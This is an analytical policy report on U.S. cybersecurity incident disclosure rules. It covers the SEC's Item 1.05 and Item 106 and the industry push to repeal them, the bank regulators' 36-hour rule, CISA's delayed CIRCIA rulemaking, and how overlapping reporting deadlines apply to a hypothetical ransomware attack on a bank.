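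The SEC's original proposal would have required companies to add up small incidents and report them once they became material together. Business Roundtable, Microsoft, SIFMA and many others objected that companies experience too many minor events to record and compare them all. Some suggested covering only related incidents. The SEC agreed that its proposal might require extensive monitoring and adopted the narrower version, adding "a series of related unauthorized occurrences" to its definition of a cybersecurity incident. A company may therefore have to report repeated small attacks by one group, or attacks by several groups through the same weakness. It does not have to add up unrelated small incidents, even though investors might learn more from those about the quality of its defenses.

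The final rule requires much less in later updates than the proposal did, but sets a shorter deadline. Under the proposal, companies would have described repairs, possible future effects and policy changes in their regular reports. The Bank Policy Institute objected that news about repairs could invite more attacks, and accounting firms found it unclear which updates belonged in which report. Under the final rule, a company that learns a fact missing from its first report has only four business days to publish it.

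More than thirty letters opposed the proposal to require companies to disclose directors' cybersecurity expertise. Companies said the requirement would press them to recruit cybersecurity specialists, who were in short supply, when boards need people who can oversee many kinds of risk. The Council of Institutional Investors wanted its members to have the information when they voted on directors. But the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended reconsidering the idea, and the SEC dropped it, concluding that it is mostly managers who design and run cybersecurity.

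At the same time, the SEC added Item 106 to Regulation S-K, its main set of requirements for the content of company filings. Item 106 requires companies to describe in each annual report how they manage material cybersecurity risks, and how managers and the board oversee them. After industry objected, the SEC also dropped details it had proposed to require here, including how a company detects attacks, how it plans to recover from them and what it changed after earlier ones.

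### What companies asked for and did not get

Companies did not win an exemption for incidents on other firms' systems. The Chamber, ITI, SIFMA and others argued that a company has little control over a cloud provider and may know little about an attack on it. The SEC answered that investors care about the effect on the company, whoever owns the computers. The exemption would have let a company escape the rule by contracting out all its information technology. The SEC accepted that companies may know less about these incidents, and it generally requires them to report only what they learn through their normal dealings with the provider.

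The SEC also rejected requests from the Bank Policy Institute and the National Association of Manufacturers to let companies "furnish" the report instead of filing it, which would have reduced their liability. It thought full liability would make reports more accurate. But it kept two protections from its original proposal. Companies get a limited safe harbor from a major antifraud provision, and those that file late can still use a simplified form to register new securities.

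Several associations wanted the definition of an incident to require actual harm. The SEC kept the word "jeopardizes" because harm can come later. For example, a company whose designs have been stolen may suffer only when a competitor uses them. The SEC also declined to set a financial threshold, since an attack can badly damage a company's reputation without an immediate measurable loss. Smaller companies received an extra 180 days to comply with Item 1.05, though some had asked for a complete exemption.

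The SEC also rejected some requests from supporters of stronger disclosure. Some commenters wanted companies to publish the value of lost business or rate each incident's severity on a standard scale. The Investor Advisory Committee suggested that companies disclose the main factors behind each materiality finding, which would have let investors check the most important judgment in the system. The final rule does not require companies to disclose those factors.

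### The campaign for repeal

The two Republican-appointed commissioners opposed the rule from the start. DLA Piper reports that Hester Peirce thought it exceeded the SEC's authority, allowed too narrow a delay for law enforcement and could help criminals. Mark Uyeda objected that it singled out cybersecurity when other risks might matter more to investors. He also noted that companies don't have to keep reassessing other events, such as a merger, after reporting them.

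Opponents first turned to Congress, where the disapproval resolution of November 2023 stalled. Their prospects at the SEC improved in January 2025, when Chair Gary Gensler left and the commission gained a Republican majority. In March, Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee asked Uyeda, by then acting chair, to withdraw the rule. The five financial associations filed their petition on May 22, a month after Paul Atkins became chair. They asked the SEC to repeal the rule or at least remove Item 1.05 and its equivalent for foreign companies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Banks Urge SEC to Repeal Cyber Disclosure Rule*.

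In January 2026, Atkins opened a review of Regulation S-K, complaining that it buried investors in immaterial information. This gave the associations a second chance to challenge the disclosure rule. Their April letter, SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), asked the SEC to repeal both Item 1.05 and Item 106. It argued that cybersecurity should not have its own disclosure item when the SEC had declined to create one for artificial intelligence, and that criminals could use the descriptions of executives' duties to impersonate the executives.

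The letter's better argument against Item 106 is that companies' descriptions have grown so alike that investors learn little from them. If the associations are right, this is a real drawback, but their own lobbying may have contributed to it. In 2022 they asked the SEC to remove specific details for security reasons, and the details it removed were among those most likely to differ between companies.

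If the SEC won't repeal the two items, the associations want it to limit the rule to systems within a company's control, delete the phrase about a series of related incidents, and confirm that the safe harbor for forward-looking statements applies to these disclosures. Their most important fallback is for the SEC to adopt the bank regulators' definition, which covers an incident only if it causes actual harm and also materially disrupts operations or is reasonably likely to. That definition might exclude the theft of millions of customer records if the business kept running. The SEC warned in 2023 that the theft of information can be material because of the harm to customers, even when the immediate financial cost is small.

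By early December 2026, more than eighteen months after the petition, the SEC appeared not to have proposed repealing either item. It had acted quickly on other disclosures. *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure* (Atkins, 2026) announced a proposal to rescind all of the SEC's 2024 climate rules. CHRO Association's *SEC's Proxy Overhaul Comes in Waves* (2026) described other proposals that year to lighten the burden on smaller companies. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) reported that the SEC proposed simplifying its executive pay rules on November 13. The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) does not list Item 106 among the provisions to amend. Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures* reported that Uyeda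 has suggested streamlining that item, which would be a milder change than the associations want.

DLA Piper explains that to repeal the rule, a new SEC majority would have to publish a proposal, invite comments and give reasons, and that it could cite a change of policy only if it also addressed the factual findings behind the rule. One finding was that late disclosure leaves shares mispriced, which lets employees, attackers and others who know about an incident profit by trading before the public learns of it.

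### Does early disclosure help attackers?

Opponents of the rule say a public report might warn intruders that the company has discovered them, or attract other criminals to a weakness the company has not yet fixed. The SEC accepted that some risk would remain even after it removed the technical details. It thought investors' need for timely information justified that risk, and noted that some companies were already disclosing attacks before they had fully dealt with them.

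The first danger depends on the attacker. A ransomware group that has demanded money already knows that the company has noticed the attack, but a spy who is quietly copying documents may not, and a public filing could give the spy time to hide or destroy evidence. The national security delay is meant for cases like this, but SIFMA argues that it is too hard to use. The company has to approach the FBI or another agency promptly after deciding that an incident is material, when it may still know little, and the government has to decide within four business days. The associations say that the process does not reliably prevent harmful disclosures. They cite their experience over the previous 18 months, but they don't give the number of requests or refusals, or describe a case in which the process failed.

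They offer no example of the second danger either. In their 2026 letter, they call public disclosure of a continuing incident "a gift for other threat actors", but name no company that criminals attacked again because of its filing. Such cases would be hard to identify, since attackers rarely explain how they chose a target. The danger may still be real, but the case for repeal rests on a plausible mechanism rather than on known harm.

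In its reply to the petition, Consumer Reports said that a company can wait to disclose while materiality is uncertain. This answers part of the concern, because the wait often leaves time for repairs. It is a weaker answer for a large and obvious attack, because the company may have to decide that the attack is material while the intruders are still in its systems.

The associations also say that early publication leaves CISA and other agencies less time to warn potential victims before attackers learn they have been discovered. The SEC had tried to address this concern in 2023 by explaining that a company may alert the government and similar companies as soon as it discovers an attack, and that doing so doesn't by itself amount to a finding of materiality. A company that acts promptly can therefore send these warnings before the disclosure clock starts.

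### The MeridianLink complaint

After attacking MeridianLink, which sells lending software to banks and credit unions, the ransomware group AlphV complained to the SEC in November 2023 that the company had not disclosed the attack under Item 1.05. SIFMA cites the case as proof that the rule gives criminals a tool for extortion.

AlphV's complaint against MeridianLink had no legal basis, because even large companies did not have to report incidents under Item 1.05 until December 18, 2023, according to Akin Gump's *SEC Adopts Final Rules on Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2023). Still, the case shows that criminals saw a use for the rule almost immediately, and a similar threat could carry more weight now that the rule is in force. A company that had honestly judged an attack to be immaterial might still pay the attackers to avoid defending that judgment to the SEC.

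But a threat to report a company's silence to the SEC works only until the company discloses the attack. Ransomware groups can also threaten to publish stolen data or contact customers, and they could still do so if the SEC repealed Item 1.05. The rule might weaken extortion in serious cases, because a company that must disclose a material attack can't lawfully keep it secret by paying a ransom. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. The associations name only one victim, MeridianLink, in their summary of the petition, and their 2026 letter repeats the argument without naming another.

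### Does the rule confuse investors?

Better evidence supports this objection. Some companies filed under Item 1.05 before they had finished assessing an incident, or while stating that they expected no material impact. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, then head of the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance, reminded companies that Item 1.05 was only for material incidents and warned that using it for others could confuse investors. Companies can announce less serious incidents under Item 8.01, a general heading for voluntary disclosures.

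Companies seem to have listened to Gerding. SIFMA counts about 50 cyber-related filings under Item 8.01 after his statement, while filings under Item 1.05 fell by more than half in 2025. The associations conclude that Item 1.05 is unnecessary because companies are using the older heading instead. But the counts would look the same if companies had simply followed Gerding's advice and moved their immaterial incidents to the proper heading. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require reading the filings. The counts are also hard to reconcile with the letter's claim that Item 1.05 has "inundated" investors with immaterial reports.

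If the SEC repealed Item 1.05, companies could still announce attacks under Item 8.01, and the general duties from before 2023 would still apply. But Item 8.01 has no deadline, so a company could choose when to disclose an attack. Investors would again depend on the arrangements that the SEC found inadequate in 2023.

The rule itself does cause some of the confusion, because it leaves companies unsure whether an incident can be material if it has no material impact. The SEC said in 2023 that damage to a company's reputation or customer relations could be a material impact, and that an incident could be material before any harm had occurred. So a company might reasonably file under Item 1.05 while expecting little effect on its profits, and some of the filings that the associations regard as mistakes may have been correct. The SEC could reduce this uncertainty by requiring companies to state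 why they consider an incident material, much as its Investor Advisory Committee suggested in 2022.

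## How did industry shape the duty to report attacks on critical infrastructure?

### The 36-hour rule for banks

The financial associations ask the SEC to adopt the bank regulators' definition of an incident, whose wording the industry helped to shape. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) proposed their reporting rule in January 2021, in *Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers* (2021). They published the final rule (2021) under the same title that November, and banks have had to comply since May 2022.

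The regulators already heard about some attacks, but often too late. Banks had 30 days, and sometimes 60, to report a suspected crime. Regulators expected to hear sooner if an intruder reached sensitive customer information, but that expectation did not cover an attack that froze a bank's payments without exposing anyone's data. The new rule was meant to alert regulators early, so that they could judge whether the bank was in danger and warn others.

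Under the rule, a bank must report a "computer-security incident" only if it is serious enough to be a "notification incident". The regulators narrowed both definitions after reading the comments.

| Provision | Proposal, January 2021 | Final rule, November 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-security incident | Actual or potential harm to a system or its data, or a violation or imminent threat of violation of security policies | Actual harm to a system or its data |
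| Notification incident | An incident that "could" materially disrupt, degrade or impair the bank's operations | An incident that has materially disrupted or degraded them, or is "reasonably likely to" |
| Start of the 36 hours | The bank "believes in good faith" that a notification incident has occurred | The bank "determines" that one has occurred |
| Notice from a service provider to its bank customers | Immediately, to at least two people, if services could suffer for four hours or more | As soon as possible after the provider determines that a material disruption of four hours or more has occurred or is reasonably likely, to a contact the bank has chosen |

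The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC received 35 comments. Most commenters supported the idea of a rule and only four opposed it, but most also thought the definitions were too broad. Bank trade associations asked the regulators to count only incidents that caused "actual" harm, and to make the duty depend on what a bank "determines". The final rule uses both words. The regulators agreed that the word "could" in their proposal covered more speculative incidents than they had intended. They said they didn't want notices about outcomes that were "merely possible, or within imagination".

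If an attacker got past all but one of the defenses around a bank's payment system, the proposal would arguably have required a report, because the attack could have caused harm and stopped payments. The final rule does not require one. When a commenter asked about near misses, meaning incidents that expose a serious hazard but cause little or no harm, the regulators answered that a near miss counts only to the extent that it actually harms a system or its data. A regulator may therefore never learn that a single control stopped the attack, even if other banks rely on the same control.

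The associations did not get everything they wanted on how much harm should trigger a report. Some commenters wanted banks to report only incidents that had actually harmed operations, but the regulators also required reports of incidents reasonably likely to disrupt them. A bank must report ransomware that has encrypted its backup data, even if its branches are open and payments are going through. The regulators also refused to exempt outages shorter than 48 hours, failures with non-malicious causes, or incidents on systems that other companies run.

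The change to the reporting clock was smaller than it looks, because the proposal had already explained that a bank could take a reasonable amount of time to decide whether it had a notification incident before the 36 hours began. The word "determines" put this explanation into the rule itself. Some commenters had found the old wording, "good faith", too vague, while others liked it because it would protect a bank that honestly but wrongly decided it had nothing to report. In the final rule, the regulators offer more reassurance about the opposite mistake, saying they generally don't expect to take action against a bank that sends a notice it wasn't required to send.

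Commenters also objected to the 36-hour deadline. Several asked for 72 hours, to match New York's rule for financial companies and the European Union's data protection law. Others asked for 48 hours, or for five business days for banks with less than $20 billion in assets. One wanted the period to start only after a bank had taken urgent measures to end the threat. The regulators kept 36 hours because the rule requires so little. A bank can call or email to report that a notification incident has occurred, without a form or analysis, whereas New York's rule comes with filing instructions and annual certifications.

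The industry therefore won a narrower definition of reportable incidents but not a longer deadline. The regulators said the narrower definition made it even more important to hear about the remaining incidents quickly. One commenter had proposed a similar trade, arguing that 36 hours could work only if the rule covered fewer incidents. The trade makes sense for bank supervision, because a supervisor mainly needs to know whether a bank can keep operating. It would suit the SEC less well, because investors may care about the theft of designs or customer records even when it doesn't interrupt business.

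### The bargain behind CIRCIA

Unlike banks, many operators of critical infrastructure had no federal supervisor to call when they were attacked, and two attacks drew Congress's attention to the problem. In 2020 Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update to network software made by SolarWinds and used it to break into the networks of federal agencies and large companies. The government learned of the campaign that December largely because FireEye, a security company that had also been breached, chose to disclose the attack. In May 2021 a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down the main fuel pipeline to the East Coast for several days.

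Before CIRCIA, the government relied on companies to volunteer information, as SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) explains. A 2015 law protected companies from liability when they shared information about threats, but did not require them to report incidents or ransom payments. JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data* describes CIRCIA as partly an attempt to fill that gap.

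An early Senate bill was much harsher than the law that passed. The Cyber Incident Notification Act of 2021, from leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, would have required reports within 24 hours. It also allowed fines of up to 0.5 percent of a company's annual revenue for each day of violation. On August 16, 2021, the American Bankers Association and two other financial groups wrote to the committee's leaders. According to ABA Banking Journal (2021), they had three main requests:

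- Companies should have 72 hours instead of 24, because they know little in the first 24 to 36 hours and would report more accurately later.
- Companies should report only events that caused actual harm, not "potential incidents".
- Any new duties should fit the rules that financial companies already followed.

The financial groups would accept a duty to report if Congress set terms they found workable. The law that President Biden signed in March 2022 met their most specific condition by setting the deadline at 72 hours and barring CISA from demanding a report sooner.

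The letter was probably only one of several influences on the 72-hour deadline. Later bills in both chambers also used 72 hours, as New York and the European Union already did. Congress kept a 24-hour deadline for reporting ransom payments. The argument about uncertainty in the first day is weak for those reports, because a company knows at once that it has paid a ransom.

The 36-hour rule, which the regulators finished three months later, also weakens the bank groups' argument about early uncertainty, but only partly, because it requires a short notice rather than a full report. A bank may know within 36 hours that its systems are failing but not know how the attackers got in. CIRCIA reports need more technical detail because they are supposed to help CISA warn other potential victims, so their longer deadline is easier to justify.

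Companies also gained milder enforcement, since the enacted law relies on subpoenas rather than daily fines when they fail to report. Congress added protections for companies that do report. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) lists exemption from public records requests, preservation of legal privilege, and a ban on regulators bringing enforcement actions based on a report's contents.

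Frank Balonis, a security executive at the software company Kiteworks, told Poireault (2026), in *US*, that the protections don't cover the underlying incident or information that a company supplies only in response to a subpoena. A regulator can still investigate an attack with its own evidence. Because a company loses the protections if it waits for a subpoena, it has a practical reason to report on time even without the threat of fines.

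This was better for companies than Item 1.05 because they have to report to the government, but the government has to keep their reports confidential. But Congress reached agreement partly by letting CISA decide the most contentious questions, which were what organizations and incidents to cover.

### What CISA proposed in 2024

CISA published its proposal on April 4, 2024. It would cover organizations in any of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors if they are too large to count as small businesses under the Small Business Administration's standards or if, whatever their size, they meet a test for their sector. The sector tests cover hospitals, communications providers and certain defense contractors, among others.

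According to Poireault, about 72,000 of the roughly 316,000 organizations that would have to comply are defense contractors and subcontractors that already report cyber incidents to the Pentagon. They are the largest group that the sector tests would bring in.

An incident would be reportable if it met any one of four tests, which Fein and colleagues summarize:

- The organization suffers a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, meaning that outsiders see its data, change it or make its systems unusable.
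- The incident seriously affects the safety and resilience of its operations.
- The incident significantly disrupts its business.
- The incident involves a significant compromise of a third party, such as a cloud provider.

The tests apply to the whole organization, so a large electric utility might have to report the theft of its personnel records even if the power supply was never in danger.

CISA also proposed to ask for extensive information, including details of the victim's systems, security controls and unrepaired weaknesses. If a company did not have all of it within 72 hours, it could submit what it had and send a supplemental report later. Companies would then have to keep their logs, communications and technical evidence for two years.

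CISA estimated the rule's total cost at about $2.6 billion over eleven years, with industry paying $1.4 billion and the government paying the rest. Industry's share averages roughly $400 a year for each covered organization, but costs vary widely. A company that avoids a serious attack may only have to read the rule, while one that suffers such an attack also has to file reports and preserve evidence.

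CISA defended this breadth by arguing that it needed enough reports to detect patterns across sectors. It also argued that incidents at large organizations were more likely to affect the public, and that these organizations were better able to report while dealing with an attack. At the June 2026 town halls, its acting director, Nick Andersen, described the purpose as "a robust national early warning capability". An early warning system needs wide coverage because attackers may try a method on an obscure company before using it on a power grid. But the need for wide coverage doesn't determine how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported, or how much each victim needs to say.

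### What the associations wanted to change

Four of the five financial associations that later petitioned the SEC to repeal Item 1.05 responded jointly to CISA in ABA, BPI, IIB and SIFMA's *CIRCIA Reporting Requirements Comment Letter* (2024). In public, they presented themselves as defending the law against the agency implementing it. American Bankers Association's *CISA Misses Mark on Proposed Cyber Incident Reporting Rule* argues that Congress wanted the government to get timely intelligence without taking front-line defenders away from their work. The same press release describes the 72-hour clock as starting when a company determines that an incident has occurred. The bank rule's clock works that way, but CIRCIA's starts when the company reasonably believes one has occurred, which may be earlier.

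Other industries made similar complaints. The law firm Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* describes objections to the number of companies covered, the expected volume of reports about minor incidents, the sensitivity of the information and the weak steps toward harmonization. The proposal did not identify any existing rule that would qualify for CIRCIA's exception for similar reports. Speakers repeated these objections, often bluntly, at four town halls in June 2026, and CyberScoop's *Industry's message on CIRCIA* quotes several of the speakers.

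Grant MacIntyre of the Auto Care Association said, "The rule includes too many companies." Two insurance groups wanted CISA to leave out their industries. The Nuclear Energy Institute wanted the rule to cover only operators that already report cyber incidents to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Many speakers asked CISA to drop the size test, under which the rule can cover a company just because it is large and belongs to a listed sector.

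Douglas Leigh of the Alliance for Chemical Distribution made the opposite complaint about small companies. An organization is covered if it meets either the size test or a sector test, so a small distributor can be covered despite its size. Leigh was right about how the tests combine, but CISA had a reason for combining them this way, since a small hospital may be the only one for a hundred miles. Dropping the size test while keeping well-chosen sector tests would answer both complaints better than exempting every small business.

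Some objections to the incident tests were stronger than others. Tim Pospisil, chief security officer of Nebraska Public Power District, feared having to report "every time some foreign entity tickles our firewall". A scan or ping that has no effect wouldn't meet any of the four tests, so his objection reflected how he feared CISA might apply the rule more than what the rule said.

The complaint about incidents on unimportant systems was stronger, since an electric utility's personnel records have little to do with supplying power. Still, the Colonial Pipeline attack shows why CISA might want reports of attacks on office systems. The ransomware hit the company's business computers, and the company shut down the pipeline as a precaution. A rule limited to attacks on the machinery that runs a pipeline might not have required a report before the shutdown.

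Samantha Burch of AHIP, which represents health insurers, asked CISA to collect "the least amount of information possible" in incident reports. Many other speakers wanted the reports to leave out descriptions of a victim's security measures. They argued that writing long answers takes time from people who are fighting an attack, and that a central collection of thousands of companies' weaknesses would be valuable to a hostile government.

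The second worry has some precedent. In January 2024, intruders got into a CISA system that chemical plants used to submit security plans, although CISA found no evidence that they took any data. CISA could address much of both worries by asking for a few urgent facts at first and requesting sensitive details only when it needs them. Narrowing the reports would lose less information than raising the threshold for reporting, because CISA can ask follow-up questions only about incidents it knows about.

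According to Fein and colleagues, CISA officials at the town halls repeatedly asked speakers who wanted narrower definitions for exact wording, examples and objective criteria. The officials were also willing to hear how CISA might reduce the contents of reports, but they did not promise to change the definitions or revisit the test for similar reports. Asking for wording made the discussion more useful, though it also favored associations with lawyers who could draft it.

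### Why the rule is late

The bank regulators took ten months to get from a proposal to a final rule, while CISA has taken more than two and a half years so far. Industry pressure explains only part of the delay, because CISA had many more comments to answer and a rule for 16 sectors is harder to write than one for banks.

CIRCIA required a final rule within eighteen months of the proposal, or by early October 2025. Before that deadline, CISA moved its target to May 2026 in the first regulatory agenda of President Trump's second term, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026* (2025). The government briefly posted the agenda on August 15 and released it on September 4, as Inside Privacy's *CISA delays cyber incident reporting rule for critical infrastructure* notes.

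The government shutdown that fall began on October 1. It may have made the delay worse, but it can't have caused the postponement, which officials had already announced in August.

There are three likelier reasons for that first postponement. Wiley's alert attributes CISA's decision to take more time to "significant public and industry pushback". CyberScoop traces some of the delay to the Trump administration's deep cuts to CISA's staff. The new administration also needed to decide whether it wanted the rule its predecessor had proposed. It is hard to say how much each contributed. Wiley advises companies that want a narrower rule, so it has an interest in believing that their comments mattered, but the hundreds of comments did give CISA a lot to reconsider.

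Funding problems contributed to the second missed target. In February 2026, CISA announced town halls for March 9 through April 2, but it had to cancel them when the Department of Homeland Security's funding lapsed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026) warned that the final rule would probably be delayed too. The meetings took place in June, about three months late.

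Even the original schedule left less than two months between the last town hall and the end of May. In that time CISA would have had to consider the feedback, revise the rule and get it through a White House review that can take 90 days. By deciding to consult companies again after they had objected to the proposal, CISA had probably made the May target impossible to meet before the money ran out.

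In early July the administration set September as the new target (Nextgov, *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*, 2026). Industry sources told CyberScoop they doubted CISA would meet it. The agency was still short of staff. In September, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026) reported that it was about to hire for these posts while it finished the rule. The draft rule reached the White House on October 1.

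CISA says that "multiple funding lapses" interfered with its work on the rule. That fairly explains the delay in the spring of 2026, but not the one the previous summer. In a report on the department's 2027 budget, the House Appropriations Committee said it was concerned about the delays and urged CISA to finish promptly.

Whatever its causes, the delay has helped companies that dislike the proposal. More than four years after CIRCIA became law, nobody has had to file a report under it. The delay also gave the associations a second round of consultation, under an administration more sympathetic to their view of regulation. One industry source wanted a third round, with another draft to review before CISA issued the final rule.

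### What the final rule may contain

CISA had not published the final rule by early December 2026. On November 10, just after CISA introduced its new voluntary reporting form, Mascellino reported that the rule was still under White House review. A full 90-day review would run until the end of December. According to *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, the White House has often cleared final rules within a few weeks, so this review has not been especially fast.

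The draft is still secret, and informed observers disagree about it. Fein and colleagues, who advise companies at the law firm Covington & Burling, expect no substantial change from the requirements that the statute and the town halls suggest. An industry source told CyberScoop that CISA seemed likely to start with a smaller, simpler rule and perhaps expand it later. Henry Young of BSA was also optimistic and expected CISA to ask for "a few of the most important pieces of information" in an emergency.

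The two predictions are partly compatible. CISA can't change the statutory deadlines, and it can shorten its questionnaire without changing who has to answer it. A large cut in the number of covered organizations would be a bigger win for the associations, but there is less evidence that one is coming. In June, CISA officials asked for help refining the sector tests but did not commit to narrowing coverage or dropping the size test.

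### The White House turns to voluntary sharing

On December 7, while the mandatory rule was still unpublished, the White House told federal agencies to encourage companies to share more information voluntarily. Agencies should "immediately review" their policies on vulnerabilities, incidents and reporting, and take any lawful steps needed to promote sharing, according to *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* (Geller, 2026). They have twelve months to do so. Officials are particularly worried about attackers' use of AI.

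The memo's main offer is a safe harbor. Agencies are supposed to propose ways to reduce the liability companies can face when they report incidents in good faith (Stan, 2026, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat*). Companies would still have to fix the weaknesses they reported. The associations have long favored this combination of voluntary reporting and legal protection, but the memo only starts a review and doesn't yet protect anyone from liability.

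It is unclear whether the older protections still apply. Congress extended the 2015 sharing law through January 30, 2026, after it had expired the previous fall. Stan reports that the protections lapsed in January, while Geller, writing on the same day, treats the law's expiry as still to come. If Stan is right, agencies are now trying to use policy to replace some of the protections that Congress used to guarantee by statute, and a company's lawyers would have reason to trust an agency's promise less than a statute.

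The memo covers incidents that companies have no legal duty to disclose. It does not replace CIRCIA, and its importance will depend on CIRCIA's final rule. If CISA raises the threshold or covers far fewer organizations, reporting will be voluntary for more attacks, and the government will learn of those only if the victims come forward. With SolarWinds, the government had to rely on FireEye's decision to do so.

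## What does harmonization change in practice?

### One attack, many clocks

Suppose ransomware hits a listed American bank at 09:00 on a Monday. The bank has a New York charter, customers in California, and an Irish-licensed subsidiary that serves Europeans. Because of the subsidiary, two European laws apply. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organizations to report breaches of personal data to a data protection authority. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial companies to report major technology incidents to their supervisor.

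An impossibly quick bank would recognize the attack, find that customer data is gone, pay the ransom and decide that the incident is material, all at 09:00. A more realistic bank learns things in stages:

- **Monday 12:00:** It reasonably believes that the attack is serious enough to report under CIRCIA.
- **Monday 15:00:** It determines that payments are failing, so it has to tell its federal and New York regulators.
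- **Monday 17:00:** The Irish subsidiary classifies the incident as major under DORA.
- **Wednesday 10:00:** Investigators find that the attackers copied the records of customers in California and Europe.
- **Wednesday 16:00:** The bank pays the ransom.
- **The second Monday:** It decides that the incident is material to investors.

The deadlines below are in New York time and assume no public holidays.

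| Report | Reporting clock | Quick bank | Realistic bank | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First DORA notice | 4 hours from classifying the incident as major, and at most 24 hours from learning of it | Monday 13:00 | Monday 21:00 | Yes |
| Federal bank regulator | 36 hours from determining that a notification incident has occurred | Tuesday 21:00 | Wednesday 03:00 | Yes |
| Ransom payment, to New York's financial regulator and CISA | 24 hours from payment | Tuesday 09:00 | Thursday 16:00 | New York only |
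| CISA, under CIRCIA | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Thursday 09:00 | Thursday 12:00 | No |
| New York's financial regulator | 72 hours from determining that a reportable incident has occurred | Thursday 09:00 | Thursday 15:00 | Yes |
| Data protection authority, under GDPR | 72 hours from learning of the breach | Thursday 09:00 | Saturday 10:00 | Yes |
| Second DORA report | 72 hours from the first notice | Thursday 13:00 | Thursday 21:00 | Yes |
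| Investors, under Item 1.05 | 4 business days from the materiality decision | Friday | Friday of week 2 | Yes |
| Customers in California | 30 days from discovering the breach | Wednesday of week 5 | Friday of week 5 | Yes |

The three rules for reporting the attack share a 72-hour limit but are not fully harmonized, because the 72 hours start with a belief under one rule, a determination under another, and the discovery of stolen data under the third. The quick bank's three reports are due at the same minute, but the realistic bank's deadlines run from Thursday noon to Saturday morning.

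Some of the dates are also open to dispute. European guidance treats ransomware that locks personal records as a breach even if nobody copies them, so an Irish official could argue that the GDPR report was due on Thursday. The SEC might think a week was too long to decide on materiality. According to JD Supra, CISA's proposal lets a company combine the incident and the ransom payment in one report within 72 hours. If the bank had already reported the incident, it would have to report the payment separately within 24 hours.

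The list is incomplete. DORA requires a final report within a month of the second report, and other states have their own rules on notifying customers. Weldon notes that if the bank also owns an investment adviser, an amended SEC rule gives the adviser 30 days to notify affected clients.

A common form would let the bank reuse its answers but would not change any of these dates. Common definitions and starting events would bring some of the dates together. Only reciprocity or repeal would reduce the number of reports.

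### The 2023 inventory

In CIRCIA, Congress created a council of federal agencies to sort out overlaps like these, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published a report based on the council's work in September 2023. The financial associations' count of 45 requirements and 22 agencies comes from that report. Skadden's *Federal Report Proposes Harmonization of Divergent Cyber Incident Reporting Regimes* (2023) adds that agencies had proposed seven more requirements. Deadlines ranged from one hour to 60 days, according to the law firm Wiley's *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting* (2023), and some rules used only the word "promptly".

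The government used 13 forms and 10 websites for incident reporting, and only three of the 22 agencies accepted another agency's form, according to the DHS report quoted in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026).

DHS made eight recommendations, including a model definition, a model clock and a common form. The model definition covers an incident that leads to any of four results, or could reasonably do so if the company is still investigating:

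- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability
- serious disruption to the company's business
- exposure of many people's personal information
- possible disruption to other critical infrastructure

DHS's model definition of a reportable incident leaves out data breaches where the stolen data was adequately encrypted. Its model deadline gives companies 72 hours to report most incidents. SecurityWeek's *DHS Publishes New Recommendations on Cyber Incident Reporting* describes the model reporting form and common grounds for delaying a report, such as a risk to a police investigation.

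Agencies did not have to adopt any of this, and Federal News Network reported that they could use some or all of the definition, depending on their authority and mission. Nobody has published a list of the agencies that adopted it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that DHS had still not reported on its progress by May 2026. The three DHS rules that the Congressional Research Service compares suggest that agencies have only partly adopted the recommendations.

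The Coast Guard's definition, finished in January 2025, closely resembles the DHS model but adds a category for incidents that could threaten the security of transportation. The Coast Guard declined to use CIRCIA's definition, kept its own reporting center and required reports "without delay". By contrast, the Transportation Security Administration's 2024 proposal aligned its definition with CISA's and would require companies to report to CISA, but within 24 hours. CISA's own proposal uses the 72-hour deadline, which CIRCIA already required.

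CISA also departed from the DHS model in that its rule would cover only incidents that have caused one of the listed effects. An attack on a port operator that might disrupt other infrastructure, but has not yet harmed anyone, could be reportable to the Coast Guard but not to CISA. An agency could therefore follow the DHS model and still differ from the largest reporting rule in the country.

A common form does not exist yet either. CISA's new voluntary form from November 2026 might become one, but Mascellino reports that CISA did not say whether it would use the form for CIRCIA.

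A newer count looks worse than the DHS one, but the two are hard to compare. In *Cybersecurity Regulations*, GAO (2026) found 117 federal cybersecurity regulations in force, 48 of which require incident reports to a total of 27 agencies. Fifteen of the 48 are in finance, where DHS had counted eight. The larger numbers do not show that the rules multiplied after 2023, because GAO counted most regulations by their place in the federal code and warned that another team might classify them differently. GAO calls the overlaps "potentially duplicative". It compared the types of report that regulations require but did not check how many reports any company files about one attack.

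### When one report can replace another

CIRCIA's exception for substantially similar reports is the government's main attempt at reciprocity. According to Jenner & Block's *CISA Announces Proposed Cyber Incident Reporting Rule*, the exception would apply only to reports already required by law, so a voluntary report to another agency would not count. The other agency would also need a "CIRCIA agreement" with CISA. Under CISA's *CIRCIA Draft Regulations* (2024), companies could rely on an agreement only if it was in effect and CISA had posted it publicly.

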